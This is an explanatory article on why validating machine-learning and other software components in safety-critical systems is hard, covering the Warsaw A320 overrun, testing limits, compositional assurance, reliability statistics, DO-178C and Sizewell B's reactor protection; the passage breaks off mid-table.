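# Validating AI components in safety-critical systems: why complete validation is hard and when checking the parts separately helps

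## What validation means, and why engineers split systems into parts

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Airliners, nuclear reactors and cars are standard examples. Before such a system enters service, its makers need good reason to believe it is safe enough, and in some industries they have become very good at establishing this. The US National Academies' *Engineering Safety-Critical Systems in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025) estimates that a person who took one commercial jet flight every day would wait about 25,000 years for a fatal accident.

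The methods behind that record were developed for components that engineers design from written requirements, and they suit AI components poorly. Engineers have long handled complicated systems by splitting them into parts, checking each part, and using the results to draw conclusions about the whole. The question is when this approach still works if one of the parts is an AI component.

### Verification and validation

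Verification means checking that a system or part meets its written specification, the document that states what it must do. Validation means checking that the specification and the finished system serve the real need safely in real use. In NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, part of the agency's systems engineering handbook, verification concerns each "shall" statement in the requirements, and validation concerns the intended purpose in the intended environment. (Machine-learning practitioners also speak of a "validation set", a batch of data they hold back while training a model. That is a different and much narrower thing.)

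A landing at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 shows how a system can pass the first check and fail the second. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain with a strong tailwind, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, killing two people. An airliner slows down with wheel brakes, spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wing to destroy lift, and thrust reversers, which turn the engines' thrust forwards. Spoilers and reversers are both dangerous in flight, so the A320's control logic kept them locked until the aircraft was on the ground. The designers had to define "on the ground" in terms that a computer could check. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the spoilers would extend only if both main landing-gear legs carried at least 6,300 kg each or the wheels on both sides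 were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers would deploy only if both legs carried that load.

The crew landed fast, banking slightly to the right against the crosswind. The right landing gear leg touched down 770 metres past the start of the runway, and the left leg registered its load nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Between those two points, the control logic classified the aircraft as airborne although it was rolling along the runway. This kept the spoilers and reversers locked, and the crew could not override the lock. The remaining 1,275 metres of wet runway were not enough to stop the aircraft.

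The commission found that the aircraft had been serviceable. O'Reilly's *Safety requirements*, a section of a software-engineering textbook, says that the program contained no errors but that its specification was incomplete because it left out a rare situation. The software therefore passes verification but fails validation, because the real need was to stop an aircraft that had landed.

The textbook version simplifies the case. The commission attributed the accident to the crew's decision to continue with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit when they could still have gone around, and named the design only as something that had affected their actions. The computer scientist Peter Ladkin, who collected engineers' arguments about the accident, reports that Clive Leyman, who had worked on the A320's landing gear, calculated that at such speeds the wings produced too much lift for the landing-gear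 legs to compress at all. Leyman also calculated that the aircraft would probably have overrun even if its tyres had not been sliding on water, and he objected that no designer can provide for every misuse. His objection points to a difficulty for validation, which is meant to show that a system is safe in real use, because somebody has to decide how much bad judgement by the crew counts as real use.

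### Two kinds of AI component

A machine-learning component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. It is usually a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers step by step until the outputs fit the examples. An aircraft might use a neural network to manage its fuel. The NASA researcher Goodloe says in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that a network might need far less computing power for this job than a conventional program.

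A knowledge-based component draws conclusions from facts and rules that people have written down. For example, an expert system in a nuclear plant's control room might have a rule that falling pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit and radioactivity in the steam line together point to a leaking steam-generator tube. A program applies such rules to the current readings and gives the operators a diagnosis.

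Goodloe defines correctness for a conventional system using a condition ψ on the starting state and a requirement φ on the result. A system S is correct if, whenever ψ holds and S runs, S finishes in a state where φ holds. Engineers can write a φ for fuel management, but nobody knows how to write one for a program that recognises birds in photographs. They may have gigabytes of pictures, but they have no statement of what makes a bird a cardinal. The National Academies' *System Engineering with Machine Learning Components for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that data specify a learned component, and that this specification is always incomplete because no one can collect data for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which some learning algorithms have difficulty meeting: for an input that lies between two training examples, the output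 should lie between the two right answers.

Anyone can read the rules in a knowledge-based component, but the rules may be false or contradict one another, or the experts may have forgotten one, as in the Warsaw case.

### Why nobody can test every input

Testing a system on every possible input would validate it without a conventional specification, provided someone could judge each output. Nobody does this because there are too many possible inputs.

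A camera image of 8 by 8 pixels, each either black or white, is too coarse to be of much use, but there are 2⁶⁴ such images, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. An image of 32 by 32 pixels in 256 shades of grey is still only the size of a desktop icon, and there are 256¹⁰²⁴ of those, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. No increase in computer speed would make it feasible to test them all.

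Simple sensors pose the same problem when the software's response depends on earlier readings. A pressure sensor with 1,024 possible readings needs only 1,024 tests if the software responds to each reading on its own, and a laptop could run them in an instant. But most control software stores earlier readings and uses them in its response, so testers have to test sequences of readings. There are 1,024¹⁰ possible sequences of ten readings, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion tests per second, testing them all would take about 40 trillion years.

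The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still allows applicants to use testing alone to rule out a hidden design defect that would disable several redundant safety channels at once. Under the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the tests must cover every combination of inputs, every sequence of inputs and every path through the logic. The same guidance acknowledges that digital systems cannot be fully tested, except for a few relatively simple designs. *Realization of an Automated T-way Combinatorial Software Testing Approach* (Elks, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019), a report for Idaho National Laboratory, states that exhaustive testing "has never proven to be practical" for a typical plant instrument.

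Engineers can reduce the number of tests by covering every pair of values instead of every combination. Four settings with three values each have 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests are enough to include every pair. This helps because most failures involve few settings. In one NASA data set that Elks and colleagues cite, 67 per cent of software failures depended on a single setting and 93 per cent on no more than two. The method works well for an instrument with a handful of settings. It is much less useful for a camera image, where a runway edge or a pedestrian is a pattern across hundreds of pixels and no two or three pixels determine the answer. Engineers can also test a random sample of realistic inputs, but this has its own statistical limits at the failure rates that aviation demands.

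### The argument for separate validation

Separate validation means validating each part against its own requirements, then using what is known about the parts and their interfaces to argue that the whole system is safe. An interface is a point where one part passes something to another, such as data, force or heat.

Suppose a system has ten parts, and engineers have sorted each part's inputs into 100 classes. A part should treat all the inputs in a class alike, so one test can stand for the whole class. Testing every combination of classes across the ten parts would take 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ tests, or over 3,000 years at a billion tests a second. Testing the parts separately would take only 10 × 100 = 1,000 tests, plus tests of the interfaces between them. Even if every part had an interface with every other, there would be only 45 pairs, and testing all 10,000 combinations of classes for each pair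 would add 450,000 tests. At one test a second, all of this would take a little over five days.

The advantage of checking parts separately grows with the system, since an eleventh part multiplies the joint count by 100 but adds only about 100,000 to the separate count. Separate checking also saves work when one part changes, because engineers repeat only the tests for that part and its interfaces. In *Modular Certification*, a study of aircraft software for NASA, John Rushby (2001) points out that a supplier could work out the safety argument for a component once and use it in many aircraft.

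Splitting a system into parts also helps with AI components. Engineers can treat the AI element as a subsystem and check it together with its interfaces, like any other. According to Pullum, in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, the definitions of verification and validation stay the same. When nobody can specify the learned part, Goodloe suggests that a specification for the components around it may sometimes be enough for safe operation. For example, it is easy to confirm that an aircraft under a learned autopilot has stayed inside a fixed boundary, whatever happens in the network, whereas no one can write a program to confirm that a network has correctly recognised a Persian cat.

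Reasoning from the parts to the whole depends on contracts, which specify what a part assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs when the assumption holds. The assumption is needed because, as Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer explain, a component has to behave properly only in certain surroundings, and checking it against all conceivable ones gives needlessly pessimistic results. Suppose a height sensor guarantees a reading correct to within five metres, ten times a second, and the flight controller assumes no more than that. Engineers can then check the controller without the sensor. If every assumption in the system has a matching guarantee, the safety of the whole should follow logically, without the 10²⁰ tests.

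The logic can fail when two parts depend on each other. Suppose an engine controller is guaranteed to stay within its limits as long as the thrust-reverser controller does, and vice versa. Both guarantees hold even if both controllers are outside their limits, so they don't prove that either stays within them. Rushby warns that such circular reasoning can be unsound and points to a rule by the computer scientist K. L. McMillan that avoids the problem. The usual fix is to reason forward in time, showing that both controllers start within their limits and that each stays there for the next step if the other has done so up to now.

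Some assumptions concern the world outside the system. The operating conditions are the stated range of situations in which the system has to work, such as daylight and a tailwind below 10 knots. The safety case combines everything into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Kelly notes in *Managing Complex Safety Cases* that engineers often break the safety case for a large system into cases for its subsystems, so that the argument follows the system's structure.

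### The condition it needs

All of this holds only if the parts affect one another solely through the described interfaces, because none of the 451,000 tests covers an undescribed interaction.

Rushby gives the example of the tyres on the supersonic airliner Concorde. In normal operation, they interact with the rest of the aircraft through the load on the wheels and the heat they give off after the undercarriage retracts. A tyre that disintegrates can also puncture the fuel tanks in the wing, an interaction that a list of normal interfaces would omit. The same tyre might be harmless on another aircraft, so examining it by itself cannot reveal the hazard. Rushby accepts that this defeats separate certification in its most general form. *Compositional Assurance*, a later talk by Rushby, distinguishes overlooked interfaces from unintended ones. Overlooked interfaces include interactions through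 the physical plant, as when two controllers with no data link between them heat the same tank of water. Unintended interfaces arise through shared resources or faults.

For software, engineers can design the system to enforce this condition. On older airliners, each function, such as the autopilot, ran on its own computer, so a fault had few ways to spread. Newer designs put many functions on shared computers, so the architecture has to enforce what Rushby calls partitioning, which prevents a failed program from touching another's memory, taking its processor time or blocking its messages. The failed program can then do harm only by sending bad data or doing its own job badly, and contracts can cover both. Rushby adds that each contract needs weaker guarantees, ranked by level, for use after a failure. Engineers also have to show that a failure at one level never pushes a neighbouring part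 down to a worse level, because failures could otherwise cascade from part to part.

Partitioning does not protect a system from physical hazards such as tanks of water or burst tyres. It also does not help when an assumption about the outside world is false, which is a particular problem with learned components. A contract may guarantee good performance in clear weather, but something has to detect whether the weather is clear. The National Academies note that this detector may also depend on machine learning and make errors.

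Certification bodies have mostly been cautious about arguing that a system is safe from separate assurance of its components. In *Compositional Certification*, Rushby knew of no stringent regime that endorsed this approach, and noted that the US Federal Aviation Administration certified only whole aircraft, engines and propellers. Nuclear regulators have since shown some support for a modular treatment of AI, but the Boeing 737 MAX crashes are evidence against the modular approach.

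Whether the condition holds depends on the particular system, so engineers have to assess the argument case by case. Each assessment needs to cover what the engineers split, what they required each part to do, what they assumed about the rest of the system, how they checked it, and what followed for the whole. At Warsaw, the weak point was an assumption about the rest of the system, namely that an aircraft on the runway presses on both landing gear legs or spins the wheels on both sides.

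## A flight-control computer: why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

On a fly-by-wire airliner such as the A320, computers rather than cables link the pilot's sidestick to the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. They read the stick and the aircraft's sensors many times a second and send commands to the surfaces. A wrong command at the wrong moment could destroy the aircraft, so flight-control software has to meet the strictest target in civil aviation, about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

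The target of one failure in a billion hours comes from a rule that a catastrophic failure must be "not anticipated to occur" in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. Engineers usually translate this into a probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013, *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*). If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet accumulates 90 million hours. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the expected number of failures is 0.9, and the fleet is more likely than not to have at least one. At 10⁻⁹, the expected number is 0.09, and the chance of at least one failure is about 9 per cent. So 10⁻⁹ is roughly the highest round figure at which an engineer can say that the failure is not expected.

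A rate of one failure in a billion hours is barely low enough for a very successful aircraft type. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, allow for 100 million to a billion flights in the life of a type, and the A320 series had already made over 62 million when they wrote. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a billion two-hour flights would produce two failures on average.

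This target led Littlewood and Strigini (1993) to ask, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, whether anyone could demonstrate such reliability before an aircraft entered service. They concluded that for complex software, the reliability anyone could demonstrate fell short of the target, often by several orders of magnitude.

### How many tests a claim needs

The calculation is easiest for software that acts only when something calls on it, such as a program that shuts down an overheating engine. Its probability of failure on demand, p, is the chance that it fails when called upon. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to claim with confidence C that the true value is no worse than p needs this chance to be at most 1 − C, because a worse program would then almost certainly have failed at least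 once. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For p = 10⁻³ and 99 per cent confidence, n is 4,603 tests without a failure. When p is small, n is very nearly 4.6/p, so showing a failure probability ten times lower requires ten times as many tests.

This is practical for some programs. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, states that 4.61 million tests are needed to support a claimed failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per demand. The paper also describes a test set-up for a control algorithm already in service that ran 320 cases a second on each processor core. At that speed, a single core would finish the tests in four hours.

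Flight-control software runs continuously, so engineers measure its failure rate per hour rather than per demand. To show with 99 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour, they would need 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 525,000 years.

In 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out a slightly stricter case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. One copy of such a system would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten copies. A test that ends at the first failure also gives weak statistical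 evidence. For 99 per cent confidence, by the formula above, 10,000 copies would have to run for 525 years.

Raw computing power is a weaker obstacle to testing than it was in 1993. Butler and Finelli assumed ten inputs a second and tests that run no faster than real flight. Their target then allows a failure on only one input in 3.6 × 10¹⁴. Ashmore's control algorithm could process about a million inputs a second on one core with its answers unchecked, so 1,000 such cores would get through 3.6 × 10¹⁴ inputs in about four days. With the checking program running as well, they would need about 36 years. A flight-control program would be harder to test, because it is much larger than Ashmore's example and its tests need a simulated aircraft that responds to every command.

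The remaining obstacle is that the simulation may be wrong. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument and accepted that cheap computers had made very extensive testing feasible. They added that doubts about the test equipment, and about the program that judges the answers, then matter more. Suppose the simulator leaves out a kind of icing that an aircraft meets once in ten million hours, and the software always fails in it. The real failure rate is then 100 times the target, and no amount of simulated flying will reveal the problem.

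Using several separately written programs that vote on each command does not avoid the problem, because engineers would still have to show that two of them almost never fail together.

### Fixing bugs and extrapolating

When a program fails in testing, developers find the cause, correct it and carry on testing, so the program should improve. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and uses it to estimate the failure rate after the latest fix. If the curve could be trusted, developers might be able to show that the program had reached the target failure rate without testing it for long enough to measure that rate directly.

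Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 at the first recorded stage to 0.00077 at the sixth. The points lie fairly close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the line's slope corresponds to each fix dividing the failure rate by about four. If the line continues, developers need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target.

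But testers have to find the 23rd bug before they can remove it. It would cause a failure on about one input in 10¹⁴, and at ten inputs a second it would take 340,000 years to appear. Testing the finished program directly would take 1.14 million years on the same assumptions, so the extrapolation cuts the testing time by a factor of about three. The saving is small because the last bugs are nearly as rare as the failures the target permits. For the other five programs in the experiment, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

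The extrapolation is also very long. The six measurements cover about three orders of magnitude, and the line has to stay straight for another eleven. Nobody can check that it does without doing the testing the model was supposed to replace.

A cautious assessor may give no credit for the fix. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, discuss a rule by Littlewood and Wright under which the assessor counts the failure and assumes that the fix changed nothing. In one of their examples, a program needs 4,602 demands if it does not fail, 9,229 in total if it fails once, and 13,855 if it fails twice.

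### What a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a record without failures allows an engineer to expect. They concluded that after t hours without a failure, and with no other evidence, there is only an even chance of another t hours without one.

The result follows from Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with prior beliefs and updates them with data. Suppose the assessor initially treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible. The chance of surviving t hours at rate λ is e^(−λt), so t hours without a failure make high rates less plausible. Averaged over the updated beliefs about λ, the chance of surviving a further s hours is t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t. To be 90 per cent sure that the fleet described above will complete its 90 million hours without a failure, the assessor would first need 810 million failure-free hours, nine times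 the fleet's total.

The same reasoning applies to demands. After 4,602 successes, an assessor with an equally open mind can be 99 per cent sure that the system will handle the next 46 demands without failure, but only 82 per cent sure that it will handle the next 1,000.

An assessor who has other evidence can claim more. The program may be very simple, mathematicians may have proved parts of it correct, or the same team may have written similar software that has run for years without trouble. The assessor can include all of this in the prior. But if the prior is strong enough to make 10⁻⁹ reachable, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior, so it is only as reliable as the assessor's initial opinion.

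Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can supply such opinions reliably. Weather forecasters and bookmakers, who make predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right, are the textbook examples of people who judge probabilities well. An expert in critical software sees comparatively few products and almost never learns their true failure rates.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a reply to this difficulty. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then looks at every prior consistent with them and uses the one that gives the worst prediction. In Strigini and Povyakalo's version, the assessor needs only one number, P, the probability that the software contains no fault that could cause a dangerous failure. They prove that in the worst case all the remaining belief sits on a single failure probability q. After a successful demands, the chance of b further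 successes is

R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(a+b)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^a],

and the assessor chooses the q that makes R smallest. Oddly, this is not the largest q. A program that fails almost every time would have failed the tests at once, so a clean record rules it out. A program with a tiny q will probably survive the future as well. The dangerous case lies in between, where the software was bad enough to fail later but had a reasonable chance of passing the tests by luck.

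When the future is as long as the past, R is about 83 per cent for P = 0.5 and 97 per cent for P = 0.9, compared with 50 per cent for an assessor who knows nothing. If the future is ten times as long as the past, R for P = 0.9 falls to about 93 per cent. A claim about an entire fleet needs a lower bound on R that holds however many flights follow, and P is such a bound because software without faults does not fail.

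Strigini and Povyakalo point out that 90 per cent confidence that the software has no faults would by itself satisfy the rule about the life of the fleet. Few people would accept that alone if the software might fail on one flight in a hundred in the remaining 10 per cent of cases, so some operating experience is also needed to limit that risk. According to Rushby and colleagues, flight tests might provide about 1,000 flights, which is far too few to support a prediction about 100 million but may be enough for the first six months with a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, they support the next six with a larger fleet, and so on. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this idea into a way of managing the introduction of a new system, provided the fleet does not grow faster than the evidence.

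Most of the method's gain comes from P. Salako and Muhammad apply conservative inference to an assessor whose partial beliefs are no stronger than those of the open-minded assessor above, and the number of failure-free demands needed rises from 4,602 to between about 39,000 and 52,000. They also accept that ultra-high targets still require prior beliefs that strongly influence the result.

The question is then whether anyone can justify a value such as 0.9 for P. An assessor might point to earlier products from the same process in which no fault was ever found, or to the proportion of faults that a verification method usually catches. But a long record without failures does not prove that the earlier products were fault-free, and the new product may differ from them in important ways. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a property that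 engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail because of a particular kind of flaw. This would at least produce a number, although the certifiers would have had little feedback on their past judgements.

### What the estimates assume

All of these calculations depend on tests that resemble real use. Testers need to draw their cases from the operational profile, which is the probability of each kind of input occurring in service. If gusty crosswind landings make up 2 per cent of real landings but 0.1 per cent of the tests, the result will mostly reflect performance in calm weather. Ashmore suggests testing against several plausible profiles when nobody is sure of the right one. This is feasible if the inputs are airspeed and altitude, but much harder for a neural network that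 processes camera images, because its output may depend on the angle of the sun or a patch of fresh tarmac, and few people record how often those conditions occur.

The calculations also assume that the tests are independent. This assumption is doubtful for flight-control software even without machine learning, since inputs a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical and the program retains information from earlier ones. Rushby and colleagues avoid part of the problem by treating a complete flight as one demand. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. If a camera on an approaching aircraft recorded a thousand images of the same runway in the same light, counting them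 as a thousand independent tests would greatly overstate the evidence.

Finally, the tester needs a reliable way to recognise a wrong answer, which engineers call a test oracle. A conventional program has a specification that provides the right answers, but a learned component may not, and its oracle is often a person labelling images. If the labellers make one mistake in a thousand, the tests provide little evidence about error rates of one in a million.

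Even when a task looks simple, it can be unclear whether the software acted correctly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a driverless car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, braking may still have been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise and how other drivers would have reacted, and the answer depends on their model. The paper also finds that when records note each failure but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed danger, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even if they try to be cautious.

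The oracle assumption is probably the hardest of these to satisfy for a learned component. A learned component also weakens the best reply to the testing problem, which is that a program may have no dangerous faults at all. Engineers can reasonably hope for this in a short conventional program, but hardly anyone would expect it of a network that recognises runways. If P, the probability of having no such faults, is zero, Strigini and Povyakalo's formula no longer gives a lower limit on long-term reliability.

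### What aviation does instead

Since testing cannot demonstrate the target, certification relies mainly on how developers write and check the software. The main guidance is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It assigns software to a level according to the worst effect that its failure could have on the aircraft, and sets more objectives at the higher levels. Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini, in *Evaluating the Assessment of S/W Fault-Freeness*, a set of slides on their theory of certification, put the number of objectives next to the failure rates that go with each level:

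| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Associated failure rate per hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| D | Minor | 10⁻³ | 26 |

Another level, E, covers software whose failure has no effect on safety. An objective might be that the detailed requirements comply with the more general ones. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must do many of the checks.

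Much of the work is tracing requirements. Suppose the aircraft needs to keep its spoilers retracted in flight. Engineers link this need to a software requirement about when the program may extend them, then to a more detailed requirement for a particular module, and then to the lines of code that implement it and the tests that check it. They follow the links in both directions to find requirements that no code implements and code that no requirement calls for, since such code may do something nobody asked for.

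Testers then write test cases from the requirements and measure how much of the code those cases exercise, which is called structural coverage. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change that decision's result by itself.

The A320's spoiler logic, described above in connection with the Warsaw accident, makes a convenient example. The spoilers may extend if the left leg and the right leg both carry enough load, or if the wheels are turning fast enough. With three conditions there are eight possible combinations, but four tests satisfy the level A criterion:

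| Left leg loaded | Right leg loaded | Wheels fast enough | Spoilers may extend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first and second rows differ only in the left leg, and their results differ, so the left leg matters. Comparing the first and third rows shows the same for the right leg, and comparing the second and fourth shows it for the wheels. The second row also describes the situation at Warsaw before the left leg registered its load. A program that kept the spoilers locked would pass this test because the specification required it. Coverage measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the code, but it cannot reveal that a requirement is wrong.

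None of this measures a failure rate either. Strigini and Povyakalo argue that there is no scientific basis for claiming that a given set of precautions will keep software's failure rate below a given level. Littlewood and Strigini had once summarised DO-178B, the previous version, as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some readers called this a caricature. Others defended the standard by arguing that, since nobody could supply such a number, certifiers were right not to demand it.

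In 2014, Rushby and colleagues proposed a theory of why the approach might nevertheless work. By the time a developer has met the objectives, the checks should no longer be finding faults, and if they were, the whole development process would be in doubt. Meeting more objectives therefore gives a certifier more confidence that the software has no dangerous faults, and this confidence is the P of conservative inference. Flight tests and the gradual growth of the fleet supply the rest of the evidence. The theory fits the remarkable safety record of airliners, but at the time it was a hypothesis, and Rushby and colleagues were still proposing experiments to find out what value of P each level justifies.

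Without a justified failure rate for a program, engineers can end up improving the wrong component. They estimate the risk to an aircraft with a fault tree, a diagram that combines the failures of individual parts. In Ashmore's example, the system fails if a program and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third part fails. The backup has a failure rate of 10⁻² and the third part has a rate of 10⁻⁵. Some engineers enter an implausibly low rate for the program, such as 10⁻³¹, so the third part accounts for practically all the estimated risk and appears to be the one to improve. If they could justify only 10⁻² for the program, the risk of the program and backup both failing would be 10⁻⁴, ten times the risk from the third part.

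These methods work poorly for learned components because no single weight in a neural network corresponds to a requirement, and one image may execute nearly all of the network's code.

### Separate parts on a shared computer

DO-178C concerns individual programs, but many of them run on shared computers, an arrangement called integrated modular avionics. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) examines the hardware and software mechanisms that keep the partitions on such a computer separate.

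Memory partitioning gives each program its own areas of memory. Whenever a program tries to read or write, the hardware checks the address against a table and blocks access outside those areas. Time partitioning gives each program fixed slots on the processor, following a schedule that engineers set before the flight. A navigation program might have 20 milliseconds in every 100. When its slot ends, a timer interrupts it, even if it is stuck in an endless loop, and the next program starts on time. An industry standard, ARINC 653, defines how programs communicate with the operating system that enforces these limits. *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics* mathematically expresses the requirement that programs not interfere with one another.

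Partitioning saves a lot of work. If a fault in a cabin-lighting program could overwrite the flight controls' memory, developers would have to treat the lighting program as level A too. With reliable partitions, they can check each program at its own level.

DO-297, the 2005 guidance for this arrangement, allows the authorities to accept a system in stages. A supplier can first present the computer and its operating system, with evidence that the partitions keep programs from interfering with one another, whatever those programs are. The authorities can then accept each application on that computer. Engineers must next show that the applications work together, and finally that the complete system works in a particular aircraft. Later projects can reuse the evidence from the early stages. Approval to fly still applies to the aircraft as a whole, and accepting a component does not certify it.

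Rushby's *Modular Certification Research Activities* says that engineers used to carry certification arguments informally from one aircraft to another, while the authorities were preparing guidance on reusable software components. Rushby wanted to extend the idea to larger modules that depend more on one another. His *Modular Certification*, the source of the contracts discussed earlier, requires evidence that each module's own behaviour is safe, that its guarantees hold when its assumptions do, and that its failures stay within stated limits. For a unit that supplies airspeed to the flight controls, engineers would have to show that the unit creates no hazard itself, that its readings are accurate when its sensors work, and that it marks its readings as invalid when the sensors fail, instead of sending a believable wrong number.

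Engineers can reuse this evidence when they install the unit in another aircraft, but they cannot reuse evidence about physical interactions. For example, engine thrust and pitch both change the airspeed, so the programs that control them can affect each other. Engineers can study these effects only in the particular aircraft or with a model of it.

A partition would also protect the programs that run beside a neural network, but the network could still send them a wrong runway position through a permitted channel. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) conclude that analysing such a model in isolation is not enough, because its interactions with other components and its surroundings are difficult to predict.

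## Reactor protection: Sizewell B and the nuclear regulators' position on AI

Sizewell B, on England's Suffolk coast, is a pressurised water reactor that began supplying electricity in 1995. Its protection system monitors conditions such as temperature, pressure, coolant flow and neutron flux (the intensity of the nuclear reaction), and shuts down, or "trips", the reactor when they leave their safe range. Computers perform most of these functions, and justifying reliance on them was a major issue during design and construction.

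A protection system is easier to assess than flight-control software because it acts only when something goes wrong. Engineers measure its reliability as the probability of failure on demand, where a demand is any event that ought to cause a trip. The target for Sizewell B's protection as a whole was 10⁻⁷, or one failure in ten million demands. Showing this with 99 per cent confidence would take 46 million tests without a failure, by the formula used above for flight-control software. At one minute per simulated demand, the tests would take about 88 years. The designers split the protection between two systems so that neither had to meet the full target.

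### Two systems for one job

The primary protection system has four separate groups of computers, called divisions, and it trips the reactor when at least two of them signal for it. One broken circuit can therefore neither block a trip nor cause one. This design gives little protection against a software error, because all four divisions run the same software on much the same readings and would fail together. Such a shared failure of supposedly independent parts is called a common-cause failure. Analysts who model the risk of a nuclear plant often make the cautious assumption that any software failure disables every redundant part that uses the software, as described in research for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

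The secondary protection system uses hard-wired magnetic logic, with no computers, and can trip the reactor by itself. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for the regulator's inspectors, gives typical failure probabilities of 10⁻³ for the primary system and 10⁻⁴ for the secondary, which multiply to 10⁻⁷. The complicated primary system therefore had the easier target, and the justification for the two systems together relied on the claim that the secondary was simple hardware.

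### Testing the primary system

To support the figure of 10⁻³, testers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the final version of the primary system. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that the claim was made at 99 per cent confidence. It therefore needed the 4,603 failure-free tests calculated earlier. Each simulated demand reproduced the readings that the sensors would give during an event such as a loss of coolant or a pump failure.

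Reactor protection meets some of the statistical assumptions that are doubtful for flight control. The system normally resets after a trip, so the software starts every demand in the same state and one test need not affect the next. Wrong answers are also easy to recognise, since every simulated event should end in a trip.

The operational profile is more difficult because nobody knows exactly how often each kind of event will occur, and a wrong estimate can weaken the result considerably. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) works through an example with 3,000 tests, which support a failure probability of about 0.001 at 95 per cent confidence. Only six of the tests cover one rare kind of event, because the testers expect it to make up 0.2 per cent of demands. If it actually makes up 10.2 per cent, the tests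 support only 0.04. Adding 300 tests of that event brings the figure down to about 0.0022, and adding 300 tests of each of the five kinds of event restores the original 0.001. Testers can therefore protect against a wrong profile with a moderate number of extra tests, provided they have identified the rare event.

At Sizewell B, the testers also had access to the hardware for only one component, a constraint that recurred at Hinkley Point C, a newer British station. This makes it a case of separate validation, and Bishop and Povyakalo's 2020 paper derives what tests of the parts can establish about the whole without assuming that the parts fail independently. The analyst lists the smallest combinations of parts whose joint failure would defeat the system, then adds up the failure-free tests for the parts in each combination. If the lowest total is N_min, the upper limit on the system's failure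 probability is

ln(1/α) / N_min,

where α is 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence and 0.01 for 99 per cent. The formula assumes the worst case, in which all the failures fall on the least-tested combination and its parts always fail together.

Bishop and Povyakalo apply this to three divisions that decide by majority vote. The tests total 3,000 in every case, and the confidence is 95 per cent:

| Tests of each division | Limit if all run the same software | Limit if each runs different software |
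|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0015 |
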